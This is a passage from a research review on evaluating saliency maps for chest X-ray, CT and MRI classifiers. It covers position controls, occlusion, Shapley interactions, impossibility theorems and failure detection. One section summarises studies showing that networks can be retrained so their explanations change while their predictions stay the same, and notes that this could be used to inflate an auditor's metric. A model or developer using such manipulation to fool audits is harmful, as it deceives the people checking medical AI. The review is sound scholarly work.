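None of these hit rates shows how much a map could score from position alone. An enlarged heart is always large and near the middle of the chest, so a map could hit it every time without containing any information about the patient. Qiu measured this effect with position-null controls, which keep the size of a predicted box but move it elsewhere. The test works as follows:

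1. Take the box predicted from the saliency map and keep its width and height.
2. Place a box of the same size in three other positions: shifted away from the prediction, at random, and in the centre of the image.
3. Score all the boxes against the annotation by the same rule.
4. For each finding, keep the control position with the highest accuracy.
5. Compare the predicted box with that control, one annotation at a time.

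The comparison uses only annotations for which one of the two boxes passes and the other fails. For lung nodules, the Grad-CAM box passed in only 13% of cases. But in one training run, only the Grad-CAM box passed for ten nodules, and there were none for which only the control passed. If the map had no advantage, each of these ten cases would be equally likely to favor either box, so the p-value is 2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.002. A map can therefore contain information about position even when its accuracy is very low.

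The table gives the DenseNet results. PACE is Qiu's own method. A box passed if at least 10% of its area overlapped the annotation. The averages weight all findings equally. Qiu corrected for testing several findings and counted a finding as a win only if the result was significant in all three training runs.

| Dataset | Map | Average accuracy | Strongest control | Difference | Findings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
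| ChestX-ray14 | CAM | 0.4896 | 0.3918 | 0.0977 | 2 of 7 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Grad-CAM | 0.5467 | 0.4057 | 0.1410 | 3 of 7 |
| ChestX-ray14 | PACE | 0.6098 | 0.3797 | 0.2301 | 5 of 7 |
| CheXlocalize | CAM | 0.6526 | 0.6059 | 0.0466 | 2 of 8 |
| CheXlocalize | Grad-CAM | 0.5975 | 0.6064 | −0.0088 | 2 of 8 |
| CheXlocalize | PACE | 0.6583 | 0.5549 | 0.1034 | 3 of 8 |

On ChestX-ray14, the control reached 80% of CAM's average accuracy. One reason is that CAM's boxes were typically 5.92 times as large as the annotated ones. A box of that size must cover 59% of the annotation to pass. Since a typical annotation covers 8.2% of the image, the box would fill about half of the radiograph and could easily pass by chance.

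The enlarged heart was the extreme case, because a fixed box passed for every annotated heart. The finding therefore cannot be used to test whether a map can locate disease, and Qiu left it out of the count, so the table gives results out of seven. Without it, CAM's average falls from 0.4896 to 0.4166. Another finding, fluid around the lungs, accounts for 46% of CAM's remaining advantage over its control.

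The number of wins changed little under other conditions. Measured by IoU, CAM still won two of seven findings and Grad-CAM won four. Across three network types and both measures, CAM and Grad-CAM each won two to four findings. PACE won four to seven under the largest-area rule.

The counts are best read as minimums because each finding has few annotated boxes and choosing the strongest of three controls makes the test strict. In Qiu's simulations with no real effect, the test gave a false positive only about 0.1% of the time. A map that did not significantly outperform the control on a finding may therefore still contain some information about its position. For pneumonia, however, CAM's accuracy was no higher than the control's even before testing for significance.

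On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM scored 0.0088 below its control. This is less than the variation between training runs (0.0155), so the two were practically equal. Without the control, an average accuracy of almost 60% would have looked like fairly good localisation.

### Radiologists against the same control

If nobody could beat the control, a saliency map's failure to beat it would be weak evidence against the map. Qiu therefore applied the same test to the radiologists' outlines. Boxes around the comparison group's outlines served as predictions, and boxes around the reference group's outlines served as the correct answers. The controls were copies of the comparison group's boxes in other positions. Qiu then swapped the two groups and also repeated the test with one box around all the areas marked for a finding.

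| Prediction | Findings won, at least 10% of the predicted box | Findings won, IoU of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reference group (roles swapped) | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Comparison group, one box per finding | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Reference group, one box per finding | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| CAM | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| PACE | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

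(The totals differ because Qiu excluded findings for which the control passed every time.)

The radiologists beat the control on four to seven of the eight findings, depending on the version, and CAM and Grad-CAM beat it on fewer in every version. The radiologists' lead is smaller than the result of seven out of eight suggests, however, and their lowest count equals PACE's highest. They also had an easier test, because Qiu used only findings that both groups had marked, which excluded 37 marked only by the reference group and 3 marked only by the comparison group.

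Swapping which group's outlines are treated as the prediction reduces the radiologists' count from seven to four under IoU, although the outlines themselves are unchanged. Qiu attributes this to the difference in size between the two groups' outlines. The IoU of two boxes is the same whichever one is treated as the prediction, but the control takes its size from the prediction, so the swap makes the control larger.

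Suppose an image is a strip 10 units long. One group of radiologists marks the middle 2 units and another marks the middle 4, so their IoU is 0.5 whichever mark is the reference. A control 2 units long can start anywhere within a range of 8 units, and its IoU with the longer mark is at least 0.1 over 4.9 of those units, or 61% of the range. A control 4 units long can start anywhere within only 6 units, and its IoU with the shorter mark is at least 0.1 over 4.9 of them, or 82%. The larger control is harder to beat, even though the radiologists agree equally well in both cases.

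### Larger models and agreement with masks

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether more powerful classifiers agree better with expert masks, as they might if they learned to use the right part of the image. The test covered 11 networks, five explanation methods and three datasets. The networks had from 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. They trained each network three times and scored maps for 600 test images per dataset.

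The table shows six of the networks. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the class than to a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table lists the rank accuracy of Grad-CAM for pets and the highest rank accuracy among the five methods for collapsed lungs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | AUROC, pets | Rank accuracy, pets | AUROC, collapsed lung | Best rank accuracy, collapsed lung |
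|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.99 | 38.3% | 0.86 | 3.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.98 | 36.8% | 0.86 | 2.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.99 | 36.8% | 0.87 | 3.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.99 | 41.1% | 0.86 | 2.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 1.00 | 31.3% | 0.83 | 2.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 1.00 | 31.5% | 0.80 | 2.3% |

The largest network had an AUROC for pets that rounded to 1 and one of the lowest agreement scores, close to the 29.7% expected from a random ranking. Using Grad-CAM on a transformer may partly explain the low agreement. But larger convolutional networks did not reliably do better than smaller ones either. On the COVID-19 images, ResNet-101 did better than the smaller ResNets in only two of ten comparisons.

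Larger models did sometimes agree better with the expert annotations. On the same COVID-19 images, for example, Grad-CAM rank accuracy rose from 22.1% for DenseNet-121 to 28.5% for DenseNet-169 and 32.3% for DenseNet-201. Cedro and Chlebus therefore conclude only that larger models do not consistently agree better. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from another, usually larger, set of images, often improved classification but did not consistently improve agreement.

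Agreement was also a poor indicator of how well a network classified. A DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest radiographs adapted badly to pets, with an AUROC of only 0.85, but its Grad-CAM rank accuracy was 35.7%, higher than either transformer's.

For collapsed lungs, several networks had an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87 but a rank accuracy of at most 3.3%. A random ranking would score 1.4%. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the annotated areas, but also note that such small masks make the score very sensitive to minor errors. Grad-CAM's coarse grid cannot fully explain the low scores, because methods that calculate a value for every pixel did not do much better.

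### Saliency and measured brain shrinkage

A single outline is a poor reference for diseases such as Alzheimer's, which affects much of the brain and differs between patients. An outline of the hippocampus, for example, would leave out a lot of relevant tissue. In the preprint *Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the expert's outline with a measurement of how each patient's brain had changed.

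Software divided each MRI scan into 95 regions. For region n in patient i, let S_n,i be the saliency divided by the region's size, and ΔV_n,i the volume that the region lost between the patient's first and last scans. The researchers calculated the correlation between S and ΔV across the 95 regions for each patient, then averaged over all I patients:

volume change score = (1/I) Σ_i corr(S_n,i , ΔV_n,i)

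A score of 1 means that saliency increases exactly linearly with volume loss, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

An ordinary network scored 0.32. Training the network on scans slightly altered to mislead it raised the score to 0.51. Also hiding blocks of the scans during training, often those with the highest gradients, raised it to 0.60. Accuracy rose too, from 85.7% to 88.2% and then to 90.2%.

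The reference, regional volume loss, comes from the patient's own scans, so it does not depend on where an expert would have drawn a border. But adding the same amount of saliency to every region does not change the correlation. Suppose three regions lose 1, 2 and 6 units of volume. Saliency values of 1, 2 and 6 give a correlation of 1, and so do values of 101, 102 and 106, although the second map is almost even. The correlation does not measure whether saliency is concentrated in the regions that shrink.

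The two quantities are also on different scales, because saliency is averaged per voxel while volume loss is a total. A region that loses 2% of 10,000 voxels therefore counts as shrinking twice as much as one that loses 10% of 1,000. The loss also occurs between two scans, whereas a classifier looking at one scan can only use the shrinkage already visible in it.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a control like Qiu's. Alzheimer's disease tends to shrink some regions more than others, so a single average map used for every patient might score well. Comparing each patient's volume loss with another patient's saliency map would show how much of the 0.60 is specific to the individual. Computing the score also requires follow-up scans, which only one of the study's four datasets had.

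### What disagreement can mean

When a saliency map does not match an expert's mark, the explanation method may be at fault rather than the classifier. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which of the two caused poor localisation. The two classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues trained were almost equally good on NIH images, with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837, but their hit rates on Stanford images differed by 19 percentage points. Grad-CAM explains the transformer poorly, so the transformer's lower hit rate is weak evidence that it relies on the wrong regions.

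A saliency map may also disagree with expert annotation because the classifier is using a shortcut. In the CheXlocalize study, the classifier detected tubes, wires and other medical devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the Grad-CAM peak fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Patients with such devices are often very ill and have their radiographs taken in bed, which changes how the image looks, and the classifier may have learned to use those changes. But devices are thin, and a coarse map could easily miss one that the classifier had used, so the hit rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

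Saliency outside the mark can also fall on valid evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the hippocampus contributed most to their network's predictions of Alzheimer's disease, but that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, also helped separate patients from healthy people. The ventricles expand as the surrounding tissue shrinks, so their enlargement is a reasonable sign of the disease. An evaluator who outlined only the hippocampus would count saliency on the ventricles as an error. A classifier may also use a region that contains no information about the disease to correct for noise in other regions.

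Finally, the annotation may be incomplete. The 40 findings that only one group of radiologists marked came from readers who already knew what to look for. If the map highlights an area that only one group marked, the map's score depends on which group's outlines serve as the reference.

Good agreement is just as ambiguous. A map can match an expert's outline because it tends to highlight the middle of the image, or because a shortcut such as a chest tube lies inside the outline. It can even match without containing any information about the classifier. Qiu tested PACE's anomaly map without CAM, and therefore without any input from the classifier. At a required IoU of 0.1, the map's average accuracy on ChestX-ray14 was 0.504, compared with 0.484 for CAM and 0.533 for Grad-CAM.

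## Changing the region and watching the prediction

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier depends on a region is to alter the region, leave the rest of the image alone and run the classifier again. Let z(x) be the class score for image x, and let x₋R be the same image with region R altered. The effect of the region is then

effect(R) = z(x) − z(x₋R)

Researchers can calculate this for many regions and check whether the most salient ones also have the largest effects.

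However, the effect depends on what replaces the region. Suppose R is part of a lung and the class is a collapsed lung. Free air is dark on a radiograph, so a black square may raise the score. A grey square in the same place may look like a mass. The classifier was not trained on radiographs with squares in them, so its response to one may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary radiographs.

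### Four ways to alter an image

Occlusion covers one small patch at a time and records how much the classifier's score changes. Apart from the choice of fill, its main weakness is patch size. An enlarged heart spans many patches, so covering one leaves most of the evidence in place and may hardly change the score.

For a deletion curve, let p_k be the probability of the class once the k most salient of K patches are gone. The area under the curve, which should be small for a faithful map, is roughly

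(p₀ + p₁ + … + p_K) / (K + 1)

Halfway along the curve, however, half the image is missing. A rapid fall may mean that the map ranked the most important patches first, or only that the classifier performs poorly on badly damaged images.

Background replacement keeps the region and swaps everything else, ideally for the backgrounds of many other images b:

retained score = average over b of z(region from x, rest from b)

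A high retained score means that the region is sufficient for the prediction, but not that it is necessary. The main weakness is that the combined image can be anatomically impossible, with one patient's lungs inside another's ribs. Any shortcut inside the region, such as a chest tube, also stays in the image.

The fourth option is to fill the region with plausible content from a generative model that has learned what scans normally look like. The effect is still measured as the difference in scores, but it now also depends on the generative model's errors. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) used such a model to replace lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, with healthy tissue. They showed two radiologists 40 small cubes of lung tissue, half real and half repainted. The radiologists told them apart 57% of the time, not significantly better than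 guessing. With so few cubes, the test could have missed a modest ability to spot the difference. A network may also react to traces that radiologists cannot see.

The researchers also tried four simple fills, such as the average brightness of the scan. On average, the importance they calculated for a nodule varied orders of magnitude more between these fills than between five runs of the generative model. The comparison is biased towards the generative model, because its runs can agree by sharing the same error, but it still shows how much an occlusion result can depend on the fill.

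Replacing a region with generated content does not always work better than blacking it out. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, studied models that answer written questions about images. They altered named parts of the anatomy and picked the part whose alteration most lowered the probability of the model's answer. Their pick matched the expert's box better when they blacked out a box around each part (average IoU 37.9%) than when a generative model repainted it (32.3%). This may be because repainting can leave some of the evidence in place.

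### When removing either region changes nothing

Suppose both lungs contain fluid, and each gives a signal of 1. A classifier could combine the two signals in several ways:

| Score | Both lungs present | One lung removed | Both lungs removed | Shapley value of each lung | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two signals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average of the two signals | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
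| Smaller of the two signals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |

In the first row, removing either lung alone has no effect, but removing both takes away the whole score. An evaluator who covers one region at a time would conclude that neither lung matters. A saliency map that gives each lung half the credit is reasonable here, although it fails the occlusion test for both lungs.

The half comes from the Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind SHAP. Here the players are regions instead of pixels. Let v(T) be the score when only the regions in set T keep their original content, and let d be the number of regions. The value of region i is

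φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain i. With two lungs, this is the average of two effects: adding the lung when the other is absent, and adding it when the other is present. In the first row, these are 1 and 0. In the last row, they are 0 and 1.

Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish the three classifiers. A term for the interaction between the lungs can. If n₁ and n₂ are 1 when a lung is present and 0 when it is not, the score in every row fits

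v = a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + a₁₂n₁n₂

with a₁₂ equal to −1, 0 and +1. A negative interaction means that the regions partly duplicate each other, and a positive one that each needs the other.

The main practical weakness is the amount of computation, since d regions have 2^d combinations. Five regions need 32 images, but 20 need more than a million. Most of these images are also heavily altered, so any problems with the fill the researchers use affect the values. Xiong and colleagues avoided most of the computation by testing only single regions and four groups chosen in advance, one of which was both lungs together.

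Redundancy also causes problems when researchers compare networks. If two features nearly always agree, one network may learn to rely on the first and another, equally accurate, on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each network, stable from one network to the next, and complete. Averaging over many networks gives the features similar credit but no longer ranks them. The average is also of limited use to a hospital, which usually has to judge the single network it has bought rather than the whole group.

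### Better overlap, lower faithfulness

Qiu compared maps from CAM, Grad-CAM and PACE, Qiu's own method, with radiologists' boxes and with the classifier's response to occlusion. To measure that response, Qiu covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the image's average brightness and recorded how the class score changed. Qiu then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each map.

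| Test | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1, DenseNet-121 | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| Correlation with occlusion, DenseNet-121 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| Correlation with occlusion, ResNet-50 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| Correlation with occlusion, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| Correlation with occlusion, CheXlocalize images | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.139 |

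PACE had the best overlap, but its correlation with occlusion was the lowest on all three networks, in every training run, and on the second dataset. This happens because PACE multiplies the CAM map by a separate network's map of unusual-looking patches, which moves saliency towards places that look abnormal, whether or not the classifier uses them. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for finding disease and CAM for explaining a prediction. The rule for drawing boxes also affects PACE's lead in overlap, but not its occlusion result, which is computed from the map without a box.

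Even CAM's correlations are low, although its values on these networks add up exactly to the class score minus the bias. The maps could still be accurate, because CAM divides the original image's score over a 7 by 7 grid, while occlusion measures how the score changes when part of the image is covered. Covering one patch also changes feature values elsewhere in the grid, and redundant evidence in other patches can keep the score high even when the covered patch is important.

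Deletion curves gave a less consistent result. PACE ranked last on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 but did better than Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Tiny. CAM and Grad-CAM swapped places between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. Two tests of faithfulness can therefore rank the same maps differently.

### Removing and inserting lung nodules

Sybil is a network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan. Researchers had already confirmed its accuracy on several groups of patients. Sobieski and colleagues wanted to know what its predictions depend on, so they treated the nodules in each scan as players and approximated Sybil's score, before its conversion to a probability, as

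score ≈ μ + Σ_i φ_i n_i + Σ_{i<j} φ_ij n_i n_j

where μ is the score for the scan with all nodules removed, and n_i is 1 if nodule i is present. They only had to repaint each nodule once, and could then combine the original and repainted pieces into all 2^N versions of a scan with N nodules.

The formula without interactions fitted most scans almost perfectly, and adding interactions removed nearly all the exceptions. Some of this fit is automatic, because a scan with one nodule has only two versions, and μ and φ₁ always match both exactly. One of the two datasets, LUNA25, has 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, which means many of its scans must have only one.

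The individual results are more informative. To measure how much of the predicted risk came from nodules, Sobieski and colleagues calculated

(risk for the original scan − risk without nodules) / risk for the original scan

For many confirmed cancers in LUNA25, the nodules' total contribution to the prediction was close to zero. In one such scan, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, so a check of accuracy alone would have counted it as a success. But the nodules individually lowered the score, their interaction cancelled that effect, and the high risk came almost entirely from the rest of the scan.

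To look for other influences, the researchers used Sybil's attention map, which shows how strongly the model weights each location. They repainted the highlighted regions and measured the effect on predicted risk. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. Other influential objects included what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown. As a control, the researchers repainted random parts of the lungs away from both the nodules and the highlighted regions, and the effects were concentrated around zero. The attention map helped them choose which regions to test, and repainting established whether those regions affected the prediction. These selected examples do not show how often electrodes distort predictions.

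Sobieski and colleagues also inserted each of 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans, producing roughly 200,000 altered scans. The same nodule raised the score more in the upper lobes than in the middle or lower ones, which fits medical knowledge, since cancer is more likely in the upper lobes. For malignant nodules but not benign ones, the effect also weakened near the pleura, the lining around the lungs, where a common type of lung cancer often starts. Distance from the pleura alone explained only 7% of the variation in the effect, but allowing for differences between nodules raised this to 46%.

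### A benchmark built from edits

Because a model may not use what an expert marked, Xiong and colleagues kept only cases in which an intervention confirmed the expert's box. They turned findings from three collections of chest radiographs into yes-or-no questions and tested six vision-language models in three steps:

1. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly.
2. A generative model repainted the area inside the expert's boxes so that the finding was gone. They kept the case only if the answer changed.
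3. The generative model repainted everything outside the boxes, in two versions. They kept the case only if the answer stayed the same both times.

Between about 1.5% and 20% of the questions passed the filter, depending on the model and the collection. The models did not necessarily rely on the wrong evidence in all the other cases. The questions concern findings that experts had marked as present, so a model that always answered "yes" would get every question right, but none would pass the filter. The filter also excludes cases where the score fell without changing the answer, and cases where redundant evidence outside the boxes kept the answer the same.

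Xiong and colleagues scored 11 existing attribution methods on the 1,880 remaining cases in which the models answered directly. The table shows five of these methods and the researchers' own, MedFocus, which blacks out named anatomical regions.

| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDR-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Part of the reference area found, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 99.9% |
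| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% | 80.6% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% | 36.7% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 13.5% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% | 80.1% |

The best existing method on ImaGenome covered nearly all of the reference area, probably by marking most of the image. Its IoU there is high mainly because the boxes in that collection are large. MedFocus takes its regions from ImaGenome's list of anatomical structures, which may help explain why its lead is largest there. On VinDR-CXR, MedFocus was barely ahead of plain occlusion.

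Part of the gap also came from the threshold. Tuning it for each model on 144 separate questions raised the average IoU from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion, compared with 37.9% for MedFocus. RISE used only 64 random masks per image, so its result may partly reflect noise. The benchmark tests models that produce text, so these figures do not transfer directly to ordinary classifiers.

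### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for a large class of methods. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A complete method gives attributions that add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- A linear method treats each feature separately when the model is just a sum of functions of single features.

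Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Grad-CAM is not complete in this sense, so the theorem does not cover it, but that is no evidence that Grad-CAM is reliable.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1, and consider three models:

- The output of model A equals the feature.
- The output of model B rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1.
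- The output of model C rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily and passes through 1 at the actual value.

Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models, so a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's.

The theorem extends this to any model class that can represent such bent lines, including ordinary neural networks of moderate size. Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output is sensitive to small changes in a watermark. If the rule detects each sensitive model with at least 80% probability, it also gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some insensitive model, so its worst-case performance is no better than random guessing.

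A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. For small changes to single features, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so these tests are not direct evidence about regional totals. But the paper also states an extension of the theorem to groups of features, so adding up pixel scores does not by itself avoid the problem.

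The theorem covers only changes too small to reach the baseline. Setting the feature to the baseline lowers the output by exactly 1 in all three models, which matches the attribution. With several regions, even this match can fail, as in the example of the two lungs.

Others have responded by changing the properties they require of an attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attribution to groups can succeed. This supports using regions if they match the groups the model actually combines. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), a preprint, keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property. But avoiding the theorem's conditions does not make a method reliable. Bilodeau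 and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which again raises the problem of making the alterations realistic.

### Networks trained to show a different map

A developer can also change a network's saliency maps on purpose. Heo and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training existing networks so that Grad-CAM highlighted a different location while accuracy stayed about the same. A company that knew an auditor would measure the lungs' share of the saliency could use the same approach to raise that share.

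This is possible because training images leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined. Suppose one corner of every radiograph is black, so its brightness x₂ is always 0. Let x₁ be the brightness of the lungs, and compare two networks:

z = x₁

z = x₁ + 9x₂

The two networks give each radiograph the same score, but in a map of plain gradients, all the saliency is on the lungs for the first network and 90% of it is on the corner for the second. Anders and colleagues showed more generally in 2020 that a developer can change a classifier's explanations without changing its behaviour on real data.

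The manipulation may have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new map is correct. Heo and colleagues used perturbation curves, which resemble deletion curves, to check whether the manipulation had significantly altered the network itself.

Such a check needs realistic alterations. In the example, covering the corner with black changes nothing, while covering it with grey at a brightness of 0.5 raises the second network's score by 4.5. The grey patch shows that the network relies on the corner in a sense, but only for images that never occur.

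### Forcing saliency into a region

If saliency outside the expected region were a reliable sign of a shortcut, training a network to keep its saliency inside should help it at new hospitals. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this idea. Two of their methods add a penalty for gradients outside a mask R. In simplified form, training minimises

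classification loss + λ × Σ_{u outside R} (gradient at pixel u)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two other methods leave the map alone. They encourage the network to produce similar internal features for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled.

The researchers first used artificial images with one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct answer. The researchers reversed this position in the test images, so an ordinary network that had learned the shortcut got them wrong. All four methods moved saliency away from the box and prevented the network from relying on it. Networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also classified better.

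In one anomalous result, integrated gradients maps highlighted the box even for a network that could not have learned the shortcut, because it was trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds. This network classified the test images well, but an evaluator who judged it by its maps would have rejected it.

On real medical images, where disease was associated with the hospital or scan angle in training, the methods again improved accuracy on data without that association. But how well a network's maps matched the expert masks was not strongly related to how well it generalised. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to a particular part of the image. If a scanner changes the contrast of the whole image, for example, a penalty on the area outside the mask cannot remove the cue inside it.

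Training with masks did improve accuracy, but the finding means that a better map is a poor measure of whether the training worked. After such training, a high regional score is also weaker evidence than before, because the training may have rewarded the score directly. Sybil's developers trained its attention to match expert annotations, yet it still raised a patient's predicted risk because of electrodes outside the body.

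## Whether regional scores identify wrong predictions

Altering an image can show what a classifier relied on, but a doctor reading a prediction also needs to know whether it is correct. Developers often offer saliency maps for this purpose, assuming that a heatmap that highlights the wrong region suggests a wrong prediction. *PulmoSight-XAI*, for example, presents its maps partly as a way to find systematic failures. But every image it explained had the finding being explained, so the set contained no false alarms to compare with correct predictions.

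### Scoring a warning signal

Failure detection gives each prediction a score that should be higher when the prediction is correct. The standard score is the classifier's confidence, such as the probability it gives to its answer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found that this score did best overall in a large comparison. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), none of the more advanced scores consistently beat it across medical datasets. The preprint *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses it as the baseline and reports that adding another signal helps less when the baseline is already good. A regional score is therefore useful for failure detection only if it provides information that confidence doesn't.

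Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence by the decision margin, the distance between a prediction and the threshold for flagging the finding:

margin = logit(p) − logit(t)

Here p is the predicted probability, averaged over the radiograph and its mirror image, t is the threshold, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.6 and t is 0.3, the margin is 0.405 + 0.847, or about 1.25. A positive margin means the classifier flags the finding. The researchers used the margin's absolute value as the confidence score, so a prediction with a probability far below the threshold also counts as confident. They also checked how closely the probabilities for the radiograph and its mirror image agreed, as another sign of reliability.

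They judged each score by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random correct decision scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct decisions have enrichments of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4, and two wrong decisions have 1.65 and 1.5. The correct decision scores higher in three of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong decisions tend to score higher than correct ones.

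### The test at three sites

Each classifier made 303,768 decisions, with 262,008 on radiographs from the NIH, 5,760 on radiographs from Stanford and 36,000 on radiographs from Hanoi's VinDr-CXR collection. Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses. They expected maps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. This was true of the DenseNet's maps for many findings, but not consistently true of the transformer's. They also expected wrong flags to have lower enrichment than correct ones, and enrichment to improve a confidence-based error detector at new hospitals.

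A reliable way to detect wrong predictions would have been useful, because the classifiers' errors changed between hospitals. The DenseNet identified 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lung tissue) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its output scores still ranked patients with edema well above those without it.

To build the detector, the researchers split the NIH test patients in half. On one half, they fitted a logistic model that estimates the probability of a correct decision from the margin and the mirror-image agreement, and a second model that also uses enrichment. They tested both models on the other half and at the new sites. The table gives the areas under the curve for flagged findings.

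| Network | Site | Wrong flags | Enrichment | Margin | Margin and mirror agreement | With enrichment added | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 5,908 of 9,296 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 226 of 480 | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 656 of 1,160 | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) |
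| Vision transformer | NIH | 6,267 of 9,603 | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| Vision transformer | Stanford | 330 of 679 | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 (−0.000 to 0.010) |
| Vision transformer | Hanoi | 946 of 1,502 | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

Enrichment was close to chance at identifying wrong predictions except for the DenseNet in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding enrichment never raised the area by more than 0.005, and the upper ends of the intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for a detector calibrated at the NIH.

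The results for single findings were even weaker. Chapagai and colleagues looked at every combination of finding and site with at least 20 correct and 20 wrong flags. Enrichment was better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations for the DenseNet and in none of 23 for the transformer. The margin was better than chance in 14 of 20 for the DenseNet and 18 of 23 for the transformer.

### Using the scores to withhold predictions

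A hospital could use a warning score for selective prediction, which *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes as withholding predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. A doctor would then decide the withheld cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that such a system has two measures of performance, coverage (the fraction of cases it keeps) and accuracy on the cases it keeps.

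In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the proportion of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Even the margin is only modestly useful for filtering out wrong flags. The Hanoi percentages imply that keeping the better half of the 1,160 flags by margin would withhold about 412 wrong flags, but also about 168 of the 504 correct ones. Using enrichment instead would withhold fewer wrong flags (about 364) and more correct ones (about 216).

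Chapagai and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint in which Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to refer to a person. Ademola and Bodhani reported only marginal gains, and they used a single dataset, so they did not test whether the combination would work at another hospital.

### Why a false alarm can have a plausible map

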